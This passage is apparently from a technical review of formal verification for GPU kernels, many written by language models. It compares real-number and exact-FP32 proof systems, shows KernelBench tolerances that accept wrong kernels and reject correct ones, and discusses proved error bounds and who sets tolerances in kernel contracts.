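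Vu and Tan's checker treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, which hides floating-point changes. It accepts atomic additions because a sum of real numbers doesn't depend on their order, so it can prove a nondeterministic kernel equivalent to a deterministic one. It also replaces each logarithm routine it recognises with the exact logarithm, which removes the routine's error from the comparison.

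Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, use language models to write proofs that the proof assistant Lean checks, so a mistake by the language model results in a failed proof rather than a false theorem. GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 single-operation kernels written in PTX, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all five kernels that combine several operations. The system also verified nine of ten production kernels, after small rewrites, and found a harmless data race in the tenth. These proofs also use exact real numbers. Zhang and colleagues state that the proofs establish nothing about rounding or overflow, which they leave to an ordinary GPU test with a tolerance.

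### Wrong kernels that pass and correct ones that fail

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, used Kuiper, a language for writing a kernel and its proof together before translating the kernel into CUDA. With human review, Claude models wrote verified solutions to all 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench, though some technical lemmas remain unproved.

For simple operations such as ReLU, the proof establishes the exact floating-point result. The paper's text gives the number of such tasks as 14, but its appendix marks 22. For the other tasks, including every matrix multiplication, the proof establishes only that the output approximates the correct real number, and it sets no bound on the error.

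Martínez and Sorensen also tested KernelBench itself. Its softmax task accepted three plainly wrong kernels:

- One lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other.
- One skipped half of the output positions.
- One stored every value one position too far to the right.

This is the task described earlier where a kernel that returns only zeros also passes, because every correct output is far smaller than the tolerance.

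KernelBench also rejected a correct kernel. A textbook matrix multiplication that adds its products from left to right failed a matrix-vector task with a maximum difference of 53.5 from PyTorch. Switching only the summation to Kahan's compensated method reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same Kuiper specification, because both compute the right sum over the real numbers. Users therefore can't tell from the proof which version is accurate enough.

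Martínez and Sorensen probably made a slip in describing the outputs as "of order one", which would make an error of 53.5 enormous. Each output is a sum of 2²⁰ products, so if the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, a typical output is about 262,000. FP32 numbers just above that size are 0.03 apart, which matches the difference that remained after compensation. The original error would then be about 0.02% of the output, twice KernelBench's allowance of about 26.

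Another five matrix multiplications, written in Triton without proofs, failed because of Triton's TF32 default. They passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³, and at the usual tolerance once the researchers requested full FP32.

### Proofs over exact bits

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) models FP32 numbers exactly, including NaN and signed zero. Its reference comes from TorchLean, a Lean library for neural networks. The proof leaves the exponential and similar functions uninterpreted, assuming only that each returns the same result for the same input. A sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + exp(−x)) passes because it applies the same operations as the reference in the same order.

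With Claude Opus 5, the system proved equivalence for all 30 KernelBench problems tried, and for 22 of them it also proved the kernel free of memory errors and data races. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the numbers were 18 and 11. The researchers chose problems their translator could handle.

The proofs catch several changes that closeness tests miss. The system rejected a ReLU kernel that returned −0 where the reference returned +0. It also rejected a softmax kernel that used `fmaxf`, which drops NaNs, and a kernel that replaced `expf` with the faster `__expf`.

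Requiring exact equality rules out useful optimisations. The order of additions is part of the specification, so a matrix multiplication that adds its products in parallel groups would fail, even if it were more accurate. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimised kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit. The system can also reject an equivalent kernel. One ReLU version matched the reference on every input, but the automatic prover couldn't prove it.

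An exact proof may not guarantee the bits that the GPU returns. Browne and colleagues' proof covers a sequential translation of the CUDA source, but by default nvcc may fuse multiplications and additions when it compiles the source. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* gives a similar warning about its own GPU support: "Lean does not look inside a compiled .cu kernel".

| System | Model of arithmetic | Kernels proved |
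|---|---|---|
| Volta (Driscoll and colleagues) | Real numbers | Convolutions, matrix multiplications, attention |
| RACER (Vu and Tan) | Real numbers | 1,698 of 2,408 production kernels |
| LARK (Zhang and colleagues) | Real numbers and −∞ | 10 of 12 single operations, 5 of 5 combined, 9 of 10 production kernels |
| Kuiper (Martínez and Sorensen) | Exact floating-point results for simple operations, unlimited approximation for the rest | 100 KernelBench tasks |
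| Browne and colleagues | Exact FP32, with functions such as exp uninterpreted | 30 of 30 selected KernelBench problems |

### Proved error bounds

A proved error bound would allow regrouping but still limit the damage from rounding. Such a theorem states that, for every input in a given range, the kernel's output is within a certain distance of the exact answer. The proof has three steps:

1. Show that the kernel would compute the right formula if it never rounded.
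2. Multiply the result of each operation by (1 + δ), as in the summation bound, and add up the largest possible effects.
3. Show that no intermediate result can overflow, and account separately for subnormals.

For the matrix-vector task above, again assuming inputs between 0 and 1, the bounds differ greatly between methods. KernelBench's allowance is about 26.

| Method | Largest possible error in a typical output |
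|---|---|
| Left to right | About 16,000 |
| Pairwise | 0.33 |
| Compensated | 0.05 |

The pairwise and compensated kernels are guaranteed to be accurate enough for any input in that range. The theorem is of little use for the left-to-right kernel, because the bound is about 300 times the difference that Martínez and Sorensen observed. Relying on worst-case bounds can therefore rule out kernels that work well in practice.

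These bounds limit the distance from the exact sum, not from PyTorch's output. PyTorch doesn't specify its order of additions, so a guarantee that the two outputs are close would have to allow for PyTorch's worst-case error as well. A bound on finite inputs also doesn't cover NaN, infinity or repeatability, which need separate clauses in the contract.

Proving such bounds takes more work than proving equivalence over the real numbers, because it also requires establishing the accuracy of every exponential and logarithm and exactly how the tensor cores round. Even without this extra work, GLM 5.3 used an average of about 315 million input tokens for each single-operation PTX kernel it proved in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. None of the five systems in the table proves a nonzero error bound. Martínez and Sorensen name such proofs as future research.

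### Who writes the contract and chooses the bound

One objection to contracts is that they take a lot of work. Veit calculates that testing 100 kernels on every combination of platform, software version, precision, shape and workload could require 90,000 tests. He proposes testing only the combinations that matter for each clause. The treatment of out-of-range indexes, for example, needs checking on every platform but at only one precision. Veit estimates that AI agents could do 50% to 60% of the work, with engineers reviewing the tolerances and references.

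The work is also reusable. As Vu and Tan point out, a few dozen operations account for nearly all the computation in a language model, and programmers rewrite them for each new chip and number format. One contract for a sum could apply to every version of that operation.

Some checks are fast enough to run in production. To test whether C is the product of A and B, Veit's program compares C·R with A·(B·R), where R is a random matrix with ten columns. This avoids repeating the full multiplication. On an NVIDIA H100, the check took 0.48% as long as the multiplication itself for 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, but 185% as long for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. This comparison also needs a tolerance because of rounding.

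The harder objection is that somebody still has to choose the bound. Veit proposes deriving it from the number format, the operation's sensitivity to error and the accuracy the application needs. Copying the measured error of an existing kernel would be circular, because that kernel would then pass by definition.

Veit's own rules don't settle how much error to allow. For 4,096 FP32 numbers between 0 and 1, the contract for sums allows an error of about 0.0005, while the paper's general advice allows about 0.003 if its logarithm is to base 2. A left-to-right sum is typically off by about 0.0017, so it would fail the contract but meet the general advice. Veit also calls the tolerance in a contract for mixed-precision training a placeholder until someone measures the noise in real training runs.

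Anyone writing a closeness test also has to choose how much error to accept, by setting atol and rtol. A contract at least opens the reasons for that choice to challenge, and its clauses on NaN and repeatability need no numerical bound. For the remaining clauses, the acceptable error has to come from measurements in the application, because Wang and colleagues' noise experiments showed that a model can tolerate much larger errors in some operations than in others.
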